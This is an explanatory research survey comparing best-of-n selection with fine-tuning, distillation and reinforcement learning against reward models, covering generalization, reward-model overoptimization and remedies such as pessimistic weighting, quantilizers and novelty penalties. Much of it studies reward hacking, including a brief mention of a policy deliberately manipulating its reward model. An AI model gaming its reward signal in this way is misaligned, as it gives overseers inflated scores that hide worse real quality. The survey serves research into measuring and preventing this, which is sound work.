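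Fine-tuning can fail even when the class contains the target rule. If the training answers end correctly but vary along the way, fine-tuning weights every bit equally, including bits that don't affect the reward. Somerstep and colleagues construct a case with K rules in the class where fine-tuning on fewer than (T × ln K)/2 examples has at least a one-in-four chance of producing a model that is right only half the time. The best-of-n bound for a finite class doesn't depend on T. With enough examples, both methods reach the full reward.

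The analysis also leads to a simple limit on how often best-of-n fails when answers are either right or wrong. Let κ be the share of the reference model's answers that the reward model labels wrongly. The failure rate is then at most

nκ + (1−α)ⁿ.

The first term bounds the chance that the reward model mislabels any of the n candidates, and the second bounds the chance that no candidate is correct. With κ = 1%, α = 50% and n = 6, the overall bound is 7.6%. If κ rises to 5% and α falls to 10% on unfamiliar prompts, the bound rises to 83%. Changing n barely helps, because more candidates reduce the second term but increase the first.

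Somerstep and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning suits tasks the model can represent exactly, and best-of-n suits tasks it can't. They connect this to a 2021 experiment by Cobbe and colleagues on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. In that experiment, selection with a trained verifier overtook fine-tuning as the number of training problems grew. Somerstep and colleagues suggest that even the 175-billion-parameter model may not have been able to fit the training answers perfectly.

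The analysis does not study a model distilled from best-of-n selection. Its fine-tuning answers come from a perfect source, while a distilled model learns from answers that an imperfect reward model picked. The analysis also draws its test prompts from the same distribution as its training prompts, so it covers new prompts but not unfamiliar ones. The case with varied training answers is probably the most relevant to distillation, since winning answers to similar prompts can differ a lot in wording.

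### Kirk and colleagues' 2023 experiments

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) tested best-of-n on prompts that differed from the training data in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*. They fine-tuned Meta's open 7-billion-parameter model, LLaMA, on human summaries of Reddit posts. They then compared this model with best-of-16 sampling from it and with a version trained by PPO, using the same reward model for both. They tested all three on Reddit posts, as in training, and on news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. GPT-4 compared each summary with a human-written one.

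Best-of-16 had the highest win rate on both tests, followed by reinforcement learning and then supervised fine-tuning. All three did worse on news than on Reddit posts, by similar amounts. The reward model's accuracy at predicting human choices fell only from 75.8% to 71.6%. Since people also agree less often about news summaries, Kirk and colleagues argue that the reward model may not have become any worse. They attribute best-of-16's whole drop to the fine-tuned model, which supplied weaker candidates on news.

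The size of the drop is uncertain, because GPT-4 seems to have judged the news summaries more harshly than people did. In a check on 25 inputs from each test set, GPT-4 chose the fine-tuned model's news summary over the reference 8% of the time, while human labellers chose it 30% of the time. On Reddit posts, GPT-4 and the labellers each chose the model's summary 40% of the time.

The order changed when the task was following instructions. Kirk and colleagues used existing models from AlpacaFarm, a research framework for learning from feedback, and reinforcement learning beat best-of-16 on all three test sets. The models' performance dropped by similar amounts on AlpacaEval, a mildly shifted set. On the hardest set, which had a larger shift and prompts that ask for several linked steps, performance dropped much less with reinforcement learning than with the other methods, including best-of-16.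 Kirk and colleagues did not investigate why the order changed.

A further experiment tested summarization models from the OPT family, with 125 million to 6.7 billion parameters, on posts that differed from the training posts in length, sentiment or subreddit. For the length shift, the training posts had fewer than 245 words and the test posts were longer. Best-of-n chose from 64 candidates, and a separate reward model, trained on the full range of data, scored the summaries. Averaged over the three shifts, best-of-n lost less quality than reinforcement learning did, and supervised fine-tuning lost the most. Best-of-n also overtook reinforcement learning in absolute score at the largest model size.

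None of these experiments included a model distilled from outputs selected by best-of-n; the supervised model learned from human summaries. But the results show that neither selection nor training against a reward model is always better on shifted prompts.

### Variety among the answers

Kirk and colleagues also measured how much the summaries varied. They drew 16 summaries for each of 500 inputs at temperature 1 and compared summaries of the same input, then separately compared one summary from each input. The table gives results for the 6.7-billion-parameter OPT models. Higher numbers mean more variety.

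| Measure | Supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning | Best-of-n |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct word sequences, same input | 0.79 | 0.07 | not reported |
| Difference in meaning, same input | 0.45 | 0.06 | not reported |
| Distinct word sequences, different inputs | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| Difference in meaning, different inputs | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.71 |

After reinforcement learning, the model gave almost the same summary each time it received the same post. Raising the KL penalty in the LLaMA experiments lowered variety further and generally reduced quality too, although a stronger penalty should in principle have kept the model closer to the more varied fine-tuned model.

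Kirk and colleagues don't report how much best-of-n answers to the same input varied, but the likelihood-ratio bound limits how far those answers can collapse toward a single one. Best-of-16 can give one particular answer half the time only if the reference model gives it at least 4.2% of the time, and a reference model rarely repeats a long answer that often. An inaccurate distilled copy lacks this protection, especially if developers trained it with backward KL.

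Variety can matter more on unfamiliar prompts, where a model's usual approach is more likely to fail. *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) suggests that some of the loss of variety is avoidable. It rewarded variety during training and tested the models on MT-Bench, a set of questions outside the training distribution. Their answers were more varied than those of models trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, and GPT-4 rated them higher. The study did not test whether distillation can also improve both variety and quality on new prompts.

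The effect may also depend on the training stage. *Attributing Model Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, an undated manuscript on EleutherAI's website, separates variety in next-token predictions from variety in complete outputs and reports that supervised and reward-based fine-tuning affect the two differently. Measurements of models trained with reinforcement learning are therefore a poor substitute for measuring a distilled model.

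### Newer comparisons

The closest recent comparison comes from Lee and Liang (2026), in *Self-Verified Distillation*. They used the same checking procedure in two ways, either to choose training data or to improve answers at inference time. The first version works as follows:

1. Draw up to eight solutions to each question from a Qwen3 model. The questions come without answers.
2. Have the same model check each solution in three stages, for consistency with the question, for factual accuracy and for correctness. Repeat each check up to five times.
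3. Keep only the solutions that pass every check.
4. Fine-tune the model on the solutions that remain.

With eight solutions and five repeats, training raised the 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy by 10.0 percentage points on problems from AIME 2026 and by 6.7 points on problems from HMMT, both mathematics competitions. Lee and Liang also report gains on new science and programming questions. In most settings, the trained model did better with a single answer than the original model did with checking at inference time.

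A model that exactly copied a selection procedure would only match its performance, so training must have added something. Training may have combined lessons from thousands of questions, whereas checking at inference time works on one question at a time. The choice of training data also mattered, since fine-tuning on unfiltered programming solutions made the model worse at programming.

This is good evidence that training on selected answers can carry over to new problems. However, the test problems were of the same general kinds as the training questions, so it is weaker evidence about very unfamiliar prompts. The method selects answers with a pass-or-fail filter rather than best-of-n.

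*Scaling Test-Time Compute Without Verification or RL is Suboptimal* (2025) proves that, for a fixed budget of data and computation, methods that use a verifier are far better than methods that only imitate successful reasoning. Experiments on mathematics with models of 3, 8 and 32 billion parameters support the proof. The verifier-based methods include reinforcement learning as well as search, so the result favours using a verifier, but not specifically at inference time. It does not necessarily contradict Lee and Liang's conclusion, because their method used verification to build the training data, which may explain why it did well.

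Training can transfer poorly to unfamiliar prompts. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026) compared models trained on one distribution of real user prompts with models trained on the distribution used for the test. Across three kinds of natural shift, the models trained on the other distribution lost 73% of comparisons on average, and the pattern held across model families and sizes. A distilled model could lose quality in a similar way if its training prompts differ from what users later send. The study didn't test whether best-of-n selection would have recovered the lost quality.

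Evidence on adversarial prompts is more limited. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) describes a method that steers a model during generation with a function trained on Reddit-style prompts. On HarmfulQA, a set of malicious questions, this method earned a higher reward than the baselines. The result suggests that inference-time methods can work on prompts very different from those used in training, but the scores came from a reward model and don't establish that the answers were safe. The method also relies on its trained function, which could fail on unfamiliar prompts.

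### Reward models on unfamiliar inputs

Kirk and colleagues' reward model transferred well from Reddit to news, but later tests show that reward models don't always transfer this well. *Reward Auditor* (2025) tested reward models on chat inputs altered in ten realistic ways. For nine models from the Skywork and InternLM2 families, between six and ten of the alterations had a statistically significant effect. Two models from the newer Skywork V2 series were affected by all ten. Statistical significance doesn't measure the size of an effect, so these counts don't establish how often best-of-n would return a worse answer.

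*When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) studied strong reward models trained with supervision from weaker ones, and found that they did worse on preference datasets other than the one used for training. The datasets differed in several ways at once, including the length of prompts and answers, so the study can't identify a single cause. Even two datasets about harmlessness used different criteria. One was based on which answer was safer, and the other on several measures of responsible AI. Some of the apparent errors may be real disagreements between labellers.

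A reward model may also have to score unfamiliar answers to familiar prompts. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024) explains that developers usually train the reward model on a fixed set of comparisons, while reinforcement learning keeps changing the answers it scores. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) warns that scores can become less reliable as the answers change. Plain best-of-n always draws its candidates from the same reference model, so this source of error doesn't grow over time. It can grow over repeated rounds of distillation, because each round draws candidates from a changed model.

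Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, show how errors in the reward model combine with poor coverage. They consider any method that can only sample answers from the reference model and score them. For any such method, there are cases in which the average true reward falls short of that of a better policy by at least

(1/4) × √C × ε.

Here ε is the reward model's root-mean-square error on the reference model's answers. C measures coverage. It is an answer's probability under the better policy divided by its probability under the reference model, averaged over the better policy's answers. If the better policy always gives an answer that the reference model gives 1% of the time, C is 100. With ε = 0.05, the shortfall is 0.125 on a scale from 0 to 1. If the reference model gives that answer only 0.25% of the time and ε doubles to 0.1, the shortfall rises to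 0.5. These are worst cases, but they show why best-of-n is vulnerable when a prompt is unfamiliar to both the reward model and the reference model.

### Whether checking is easier to learn than producing

Judging an answer can be easier than writing one, which is one reason to keep using the reward model. Checking a completed Sudoku takes seconds, but solving one may take an hour. Kirk and colleagues give the example of toxic text, which is probably easier to spot than to avoid writing in every situation. If a simple rule for judging answers still works on new prompts but the complicated skill of writing answers doesn't, best-of-n should do better than a model trained to imitate it.

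In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) make a related argument about why reinforcement learning with a reward model often beats training directly on the same human preferences. The best-supported explanation they examined was that a simple reward model is easier to learn from the data. Reinforcement learning can then narrow its search to policies that do well under a simple reward model. Their argument supports using a reward model during training, but not necessarily running one on every prompt.

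The main objection is that the reward model learns only from its pretraining and its preference data. Swamy and colleagues themselves point out that passing the data through a reward model can only lose information, and sampling from the policy can't create any. If the preference data contain nothing about contract law, the reward model may be as unreliable on legal questions as a policy trained on the same data.

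This objection is weaker when the alternative is a distilled model. The distilled model learns only from the answers that the reward model picked on the training prompts, not from the original preference data. Those answers may contain little information about how the reward model would rank answers to a legal question, even if it would rank them well. Using the reward model to score answers to the new prompt can therefore supply information that distillation left out. Developers can narrow this gap by distilling on a wider range of prompts, which needs no new human labels. But if the reward model ranks legal answers badly, distilling on legal prompts will teach the model to imitate bad choices.

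*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) offers some evidence on whether a separate scorer generalizes better than a policy. Any trained policy defines an implicit reward, which is a constant times the logarithm of the ratio between an answer's probability under the policy and its probability under the reference model. For an exact copy of best-of-n, this logarithm rises with the reward quantile, so the implicit reward ranks answers in the same order as the reward model. Razin and colleagues trained explicit and implicit reward models on the same preference data, with the same loss and starting model, and compared how well they ranked new answers.

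Explicit and implicit reward models differed most when answers had the same meaning but different wording. In one test, the models learned to prefer agreement with a statement to disagreement. On paraphrased answers, the explicit models were right every time, while the implicit ones were right only about 2% of the time. Razin and colleagues attribute this gap to the training updates. An explicit reward model scores the network's internal representation of an answer, which tends to be similar for answers with similar meanings. An implicit one depends on the probabilities of particular tokens, so training that raises the score of one wording can lower the score of another.

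In more realistic tests, explicit reward models trained on chat data lost some accuracy when the answers were paraphrased or translated into French or Spanish, but they were again more robust than implicit models. They had no advantage when the subject changed from chat to mathematics or code, where the implicit models did as well or better. A separate scorer may therefore help more with unfamiliar wording than with unfamiliar subjects. This evidence is indirect, because the implicit models were trained on preference pairs instead of best-of-n winners. Razin and colleagues also tested only how well the models ranked answers, so the results don't show how well they wrote them.

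In another experiment, Razin and colleagues trained models with 1 billion parameters to judge whether a route through a network visits every point once and returns to its start. The implicit reward models ranked 99.3% of test pairs correctly, compared with 98.0% for the explicit ones, but never produced a correct route. Razin and colleagues conclude that having to learn to produce answers doesn't explain why implicit reward models rank badly. The result also shows that a policy can assign higher probabilities to correct answers than to wrong ones while both remain too unlikely for it to produce. Best-of-n would also fail at such a task unless its reference model sometimes produced a correct route.

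## Reward hacking when selecting at inference time

Drawing more candidates doesn't always improve best-of-n. A larger n provides more good answers to choose from, but it also raises the chance that a flaw in the reward model gives a worse answer the highest score. This can happen even when the prompt resembles those in the reward model's training data, because a rare kind of answer can be as different from that data as a new subject would be.

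### Why gold reward can rise and then fall

Suppose a reward model ranks answers correctly except at the very top, where the highest-scoring 1% are worthless answers that exploit a flaw. Let these have a gold reward of 0, and let every other answer have a gold reward equal to its reward quantile. By ordinary standards this is an accurate reward model, since it orders about 98% of random pairs correctly. Increasing n then has the following effects:

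1. The best ordinary candidate improves, quickly at first and then slowly.
2. The chance that at least one candidate exploits the flaw, 1 − 0.99ⁿ, keeps growing.
3. Whenever such a candidate appears, it outscores every ordinary one and wins.

The average gold reward is n/(n+1) × 0.99^(n+1).

| n | Chance that a candidate exploits the flaw | Average gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.49 |
| 4 | 4% | 0.76 |
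| 10 | 10% | 0.81 |
| 64 | 47% | 0.51 |
| 256 | 92% | 0.08 |

The average reward quantile rises throughout, from 0.5 to 0.996, so an operator who watches only the proxy score sees steady improvement. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the winner tends to have overestimated the item's value.

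The same calculation works for any reward model. If g(Q) is the average gold reward of answers at quantile Q, best-of-n has an average gold reward of

∫ g(Q) × nQ^(n−1) dQ, taken from 0 to 1.

As n grows, the integral depends more and more on the top of the ranking. If g rises all the way to the top, a larger n always helps.

The average gold reward can change direction more than once as n grows, although Khalaf and colleagues state a theorem that it changes direction at most once, whatever the gold reward is. Suppose answers are ranked by proxy reward, and the gold reward is 1 for those between the 50th and 90th percentiles and for the top 0.1%, and 0 for all others. The average gold reward is then 0.40 at n = 1, 0.61 at n = 3, 0.05 at n = 40 and 0.63 at n = 1,000, so it changes direction twice. The theorem does hold if the gold reward changes direction at most once along the ranking, which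 may well be the usual case.

### The 2022 experiment

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the first careful measurements of this rise and fall. They used a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the gold scorer and had it label 100,000 pairs of answers, with the higher-scoring answer in each pair marked as preferred. They trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on these labels. They then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter language model against each proxy, using either best-of-n or PPO, and tracked the gold score.

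They measured distance from the reference model as d, the square root of the KL divergence. Two simple curves fitted the gain in gold score:

best-of-n: d(a − bd)

reinforcement learning: d(a − b ln d)

The coefficients a and b differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy. The gold score's initial rise is set by a, and b sets how strongly overoptimization lowers it. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to zero at twice that distance, which is four times the peak divergence. The reinforcement learning curve declines more gently after its peak and returns to zero at about 7.4 times the peak divergence. The reinforcement learning formula can't be right very close to the reference model, because its slope there is infinite.

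The divergence of best-of-n grows only with the logarithm of n, so the gain can take a great many samples to decline. With made-up coefficients of a = 1 and b = 0.25, the gain peaks at 1.0 when n is about 150, is still 0.66 at n = 60,000, and would reach zero at about 24 million candidates.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats. They then tested its prediction up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats, and the results matched. This makes the formula more credible than if they had fitted it to all the data afterwards.

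Larger proxies had smaller values of b, so they withstood more optimization. More training data also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did barely better than chance. A language model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimization than one with 1.2 billion because it was better to begin with, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence.

Gao and colleagues connect the two coefficients to different kinds of error in the reward model. Random noise makes the gold score rise more slowly than the proxy score. If the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, and the gold score and the noise are normally distributed with equal variance, each gain of 1 in the proxy score brings an average gain of 0.5 in the gold score. Noise of this kind never makes the gold score fall. The gold score falls only if the errors get worse among high-scoring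 answers. For example, a reward model may learn from its training data that longer answers are better, then give high scores to answers far longer than any it was trained on. Gao and colleagues think that errors of this kind explain most of the decline.

They also warned about a third possibility, in which the policy deliberately manipulates the reward model. They considered their models too weak to do this and advised caution in extrapolating the curves to stronger ones. The gold scorer in the synthetic setup was also itself a reward model, so the experiment can't reveal errors the gold scorer shared with the proxies, or cases where labels fail to capture what people want.

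### Selection compared with reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to reach its peak performance and to overoptimize. Each update starts from the previous policy, and without a KL penalty the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps.

The two methods looked much more alike when Gao and colleagues plotted gold score against proxy score. Reinforcement learning at first had a lower gold score than best-of-n at the same proxy score, but it later peaked at a higher gold score. So in this experiment, reinforcement learning's larger divergence didn't mean that it exploited the reward model more for a given proxy score.

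Gao and colleagues conclude that KL divergence is a poor way to compare how much different methods optimize. Training can change a model's style in ways that add divergence without affecting the proxy or gold score, while a small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour a great deal. Their tests of the KL penalty support this conclusion. The penalty raised the proxy score at a given divergence but not the gold score, so it was no better than stopping training early. They caution that this result may depend heavily on the training settings.

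The experiment included no distilled model, so it doesn't show whether either curve describes one.

### How far preference data can support selection

Gao and colleagues varied the amount of preference data but found no clean formula for its effect. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. In their model, each possible answer has an independent, normally distributed gold reward with standard deviation σ, and a developer has M comparisons between pairs of answers. For any policy within K nats of the reference model, the average gain in gold reward is at most

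σ√(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}).

Here p is the chance that an answer in the data is also a possible answer to the new prompt, so it measures how well the data carry over between prompts.

The first limit, σ√(2K), equals Mroueh's bound on the reward gain. The second comes from counting answers. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM are relevant to the new prompt. The developer has no information about any other answer, so it can do no better than pick the best of those 2pM. The largest of m normal draws exceeds the mean by about σ√(2 ln m), and setting m = 2pM gives the second limit. Aouad and colleagues also construct a set of comparisons and a proxy that reach the bound up to a constant factor, even when the preference labels are noisy.

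The formula suggests that developers should let K grow with the logarithm of M. For best-of-n, K is close to ln n − 1 when n is large, so ten times as many comparisons would justify about ten times as many candidates. The benefit is small, though. With p = 0.001, going from 300,000 to 3 million comparisons raises the limit from 3.6σ to 4.2σ.

This theory describes a ceiling but doesn't explain the decline beyond it. Its proxy scores each answer by its expected gold reward given the data, so choosing a higher-scoring answer never lowers the expected gold reward. Gold reward declines with real reward models because their scores aren't calibrated this way.

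Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a gold scorer of 70 billion parameters and Qwen3 proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model wrote 600 answers to each of 1,000 real user prompts. They split each prompt's answers into 300 pairs and trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 of these pairs. For testing, they drew 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts and recorded the highest gold reward that best-of-n reached at any n up to 8,192.

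For the smallest proxy, a line in √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold reward, compared with 99.0% for ln M, 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. Gains clearly slow as the data grow, but the evidence that √(ln M) fits better than ln M is weaker. The difference between these two fits was not statistically significant for the smallest proxy, and with noisy labels ln M fitted slightly better. The difference was significant for the two larger proxies when the labels had no noise.

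Aouad and colleagues repeated the analysis with exponential tilting and found the same pattern, with fits almost as close as those for best-of-n. They computed the tilted policy by reweighting the same 8,192 answers rather than training a policy. The agreement therefore applies to the ideal result of KL-penalized reinforcement learning, but a real training run could find answers that never appear in such a sample. They propose testing policy training and human preferences next.

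### Is best-of-n the best way to use a flawed reward model?

In two theoretical analyses, best-of-n does harm when n is too large, but their conclusions differ on how good it is when n is well chosen.

Huang and colleagues measure success by average gold reward, on a scale from 0 to 1. Leaving out constants and logarithms, they show that best-of-n falls short of a better policy by at most about

C/n + ε√n.

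As in their lower bound, C is larger when coverage is poorer, and ε is the reward model's root-mean-square error. The first term shrinks as n grows because a larger set of candidates is more likely to include a good answer. The second term follows from the likelihood-ratio bound, which implies that best-of-n can raise the mean squared error by a factor of at most n, and therefore the root-mean-square error by a factor of at most √n.

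With C = 10 and ε = 0.01, the sum is 0.67 at n = 16, 0.19 at n = 159 and 1.0 at n = 10,000. These are worst-case guarantees, but Huang and colleagues also construct cases in which best-of-n falls short by about ε√n. They also prove that no choice of n can guarantee a shortfall much below ε^(2/3), even when coverage is good. The best possible method would have a shortfall of about ε in these cases. If ε is 0.001, best-of-n can guarantee a shortfall of about 0.01 at best, compared with about 0.001 for the best possible method.

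Best-of-n with a well-chosen n nearly matches the best possible guarantee under a stricter coverage condition. This condition requires that no answer be much more likely under the better policy than under the reference model. Tasks with right and wrong answers can satisfy it because the ideal policy can be the reference model restricted to correct answers, which raises the probability of every correct answer by the same factor.

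The weakness of best-of-n in this analysis is that n has two jobs. It sets how many answers the system examines and also how strongly it trusts the reward model. Huang and colleagues separate these in a method called InferenceTimePessimism:

1. Draw n answers and score them.
2. Give each answer the weight max(0, (r − λ)/β), where r is its score, β sets the degree of caution, and λ is chosen to make the average weight 1.
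3. Go through a set of draws from the reference model, accepting each with a probability proportional to its weight, and return the first accepted answer.

Suppose four equally likely answers score 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and β is 0.2. Then λ is 0.33, and the method returns the four answers with probabilities of 0%, 8%, 33% and 58%. Best-of-n would return the top answer more often as n grew. This method's weights don't depend on the number of samples, so drawing more makes the result more precise without giving extreme scores more weight. Huang and colleagues prove that with a suitable β, the method achieves the best possible guarantee.

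In experiments by Huang and colleagues, the pessimistic method showed a clear benefit mainly with weak reward models. On GSM8K, with 8,192 candidates from the small model Phi-3-Mini and a reward model of 1.4 billion parameters, best-of-n lowered accuracy by 5.6% relative to the reference model, while the pessimistic method raised it by 0.9%. With a reward model of 7 billion parameters, best-of-n raised accuracy by 13.1% and the pessimistic method by 12.4%. The comparison somewhat favours the pessimistic method, because Huang and colleagues tuned β but kept n fixed.

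*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* changes three of the assumptions.

| | Huang and colleagues | *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of success | Average gold reward | Win rate under the gold reward |
| Error of the reward model | Root-mean-square difference in scores | Share of random pairs put in the wrong order |
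| Coverage | Average likelihood ratio | Probability beyond M times the reference model's |
| Best-of-n with a well-chosen n | Suboptimal in general | Optimal up to a logarithmic factor |
| Best-of-n with a very large n | Harmful | Harmful |

The new measure of error suits best-of-n because both depend only on the order of the scores. The coverage measure adds up, over all answers, how far the better policy's probability exceeds M times the reference model's. If the better policy always gives the same answer, which the reference model gives 1% of the time, the total is 0.84 at M = 16 and zero once M reaches 100.

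Up to logarithms, the shortfall in win rate is then at most about n times the pairwise error, plus the excess at M = n. In general, no method that only samples and scores can improve on the best value of this bound. The pairwise error term still allows serious reward hacking. In the example with the worthless 1%, the pairwise error is about 0.02, so the bound guarantees nothing from n = 50 onwards, and the gold reward has fallen to 0.51 by n = 64.

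Most of the disagreement comes from measuring win rate instead of average reward. The cases that Huang and colleagues construct against best-of-n depend on rare answers with unusually high rewards. Suppose one answer has a gold reward of 1.0 and another 0.7, and both are better than 99% of what the reference model writes. Choosing the second lowers average reward by 0.3 but win rate by at most 0.01. When answers are simply right or wrong, the two measures are equivalent and lead to the same conclusion about best-of-n.

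The two results are compatible, and which is more useful depends on what the gold reward has to capture. Win rate suits ordinary chat, but average reward is often more informative for safety, because win rate can count a dangerous answer and a slightly clumsy one as equal losses.

The paper also gives a simple way to prevent the decline at large n, which is to draw n answers and return one at random from the top 1/M of them. For large n this is a quantilizer, and no answer becomes more than about M times as likely as in a single draw, however large n gets. In the example where 1% of answers are worthless, setting M = 10 gives a worthless answer about 10% of the time and an average gold reward of about 0.85, even with thousands of candidates. According to the paper, best-of-n is still likely to remain the more common choice where n can be tuned, since M needs tuning too.

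### Stopping before the peak

HedgeTune, the method of Khalaf and colleagues, estimates the n at which the gold reward stops rising. Setting the derivative of the integral for average gold reward to zero gives

∫ g(Q) × (1 + n ln Q) × Q^(n−1) dQ = 0.

In the example with the worthless 1%, solving for n gives 9.5, which matches the table. To use the method, a developer needs gold rewards for a sample of answers, perhaps from a judge model too expensive to run on every query. The developer converts the proxy scores to quantiles, estimates g from the sample and solves for n. The same approach can tune the temperature of soft best-of-n.

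In one test, Khalaf and colleagues generated 60,000 answers to a single summarization prompt and altered the proxy so that, among the top 5%, higher proxy scores meant lower gold rewards. With about 50 or more candidates, soft best-of-n with a tuned temperature averaged about 10% more gold reward than ordinary best-of-n. They also trained proxies on preferences from a larger reward model, and tuning again avoided the decline in gold reward. When a proxy was wrong throughout, not selecting at all worked best.

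Because the gold reward can change direction more than once as n grows, a solution to the equation may be a trough or a minor peak. Comparing gold rewards across a range of n is a simple safeguard. An n tuned to the average across prompts can also be too large for some of them. Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026), in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, extend the idea to several scorers, using a small sample of gold rewards to set each scorer's weight.

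### Penalizing unusual answers

A second remedy lowers the scores of answers on which the reward model is likely to be unreliable. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, do this with a predictor network. They train it to reproduce the reward model's internal activations on ordinary answers from the reference model, so it makes larger errors on unusual answers. At inference time, the system subtracts a multiple of the predictor's squared error from each candidate's reward score and returns the candidate with the highest adjusted score.

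On GSM8K, with candidates from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, ordinary best-of-n peaked at 79.3% accuracy and fell to 71.5% at n = 512. With the penalty, accuracy peaked at 82.6% and was still 81.1% at n = 512. A predictor trained on the outputs of a random network, a standard way to detect novelty, worked much less well. This suggests that measuring novelty through the reward model's own features helps.

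The penalty also helped on other subjects, even though Yu and colleagues trained the predictor only on GSM8K. On BigBench-Hard, a varied set of reasoning problems, the penalty raised accuracy at n = 512 from 1.7% with the reward model alone to 11.0%. Ignoring the reward score and choosing the most ordinary answer gave 22.1%. The reward model was apparently so misleading on these problems that using its score lowered accuracy.

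The penalty lowers the scores of answers that are unusual because they are better than most. It also offers little protection when the reward model overrates a common kind of answer.

### Adjusting to the spread of scores

The right degree of caution may differ from prompt to prompt. In *Best-of-Tails*, Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026) adjust it according to how the highest scores are distributed. Based on their analysis, they favour strong selection when very few answers score near the maximum, because it is needed to find the rare good ones. When many answers score near the maximum, selection helps less and the reward model's errors matter more, so they favour the gentler weighting of InferenceTimePessimism.

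Their method scales the scores to lie between 0 and 1 and takes the K highest of the n scores, with K set to about √n. For each of these, it calculates

ln((1 − next score below the top K)/(1 − this score)),

and the average is the tail index κ. The index then determines a parameter α = 1 + κ/(κ + κ₀), where κ₀ is a constant set in advance. The system picks a candidate at random with weights that depend on α. Near α = 1 the weights are exponential, as in soft best-of-n, and at α = 2 they are linear, as in the pessimistic method.

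With κ₀ = 0.1, if the five highest scores for one prompt are 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5, κ is 0.81 and α is 1.89, so selection is cautious. If they are 0.50, 0.49, 0.48, 0.47 and 0.46, κ is 0.05 and α is 1.32, which allows stronger selection.

Hsu and colleagues tested Best-of-Tails with up to 1,024 candidates. On the instruction-following prompts of AlpacaFarm, gold reward eventually fell with best-of-n and soft best-of-n and stopped improving early with the pessimistic method, while Best-of-Tails kept gold reward high. The tail index varied widely among 500 prompts, which supports adjusting selection to each prompt.

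The estimate of κ is noisy with fewer than about 50 candidates, and the formula for α is a rule of thumb. Many answers to a prompt may also score high either because the prompt is easy or because the reward model has a common flaw. The method can't distinguish these cases from the spread of proxy scores, so it applies the same caution to both. Hsu and colleagues suggest distilling the adjusted policy into a model to avoid the extra compute that sampling requires, but they did not test whether the trained model would still resist reward hacking.

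## Whether training makes reward hacking worse than selection does

Both selection and training can exploit a flawed reward model. A fair comparison requires the same proxy score for both, because a method that barely raises the score has little chance to exploit the reward model's errors. In December 2022, several researchers argued about this comparison on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, in the comments on Buck Shlegeris's post about reinforcement learning from human feedback.

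### The argument that training breaks a useful correlation

A commenter with the username Davidad argued in four steps that filtering finished answers, as best-of-n does, is safer than reinforcement learning:

1. Human feedback is systematically wrong. People approve of an impressive invented argument more than of "I don't know".
2. In ordinary text, the features that impress people, such as looking well reasoned, tend to occur together with the features they want, such as being consistent with known facts. A model trained to predict text keeps some of this correlation.
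3. Reinforcement learning pushes the model towards the impressive features and breaks the correlation.
4. Filtering keeps the correlation, so answers that pass are more likely to have the features people wanted.

Shlegeris accepted the first two steps and was unsure about the others. He replied that KL-penalized reinforcement learning, if it reaches its optimum, is exponential tilting. Like best-of-n, it multiplies each answer's probability by a factor that depends only on the score. If the reference model writes nine sound answers for every unsound one at a given score, both methods keep that ratio. The third step therefore holds only if real training falls short of that optimum.

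Davidad thought training probably makes reward hacking worse than selection does. He argued that with a small penalty, the model might collapse onto a few answers before the penalty has much effect, and that with a very large penalty, the model would hardly respond to feedback. Lawrence Chan answered that developers can raise the penalty if the model collapses, and that filtering for a high proxy score involves the same trade-off. Shlegeris concluded that the comparison depends on how scores and quality are jointly distributed, so there is no general reason to expect training to be worse.

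Erik Jenner objected to the fourth step, arguing that strong enough filtering can also break the correlation, for example if the answers people find most convincing are simple and false. Filtering might look safer, he suggested, only because nobody filters hard enough to match a trained model's scores. Davidad considered this breakdown in the correlation a minor problem because he expected some answers to be both as convincing and as useful as possible. Rohin Shah, another commenter, thought it might affect filtering more than training, since filtering can reach a high score only by finding more extreme samples, while training can change how the model produces its answers.

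### Two correlated quantities

Jenner then gave an example with two normally distributed quantities, which can stand for an answer's proxy score and its true quality. Suppose each has a standard deviation of 1 and their correlation is 0.6. The highest of 1,000 proxy scores is on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean. Quality rises on average by 0.6 standard deviations for each standard deviation of proxy score, so the selected answer's quality is on average 1.94 standard deviations above the mean.

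Training could change the distribution of answers until a single answer typically scores as high on the proxy as the best of n. If training shifts only the mean of the proxy score, quality doesn't improve, so the two methods have very different results despite having the same average proxy score.

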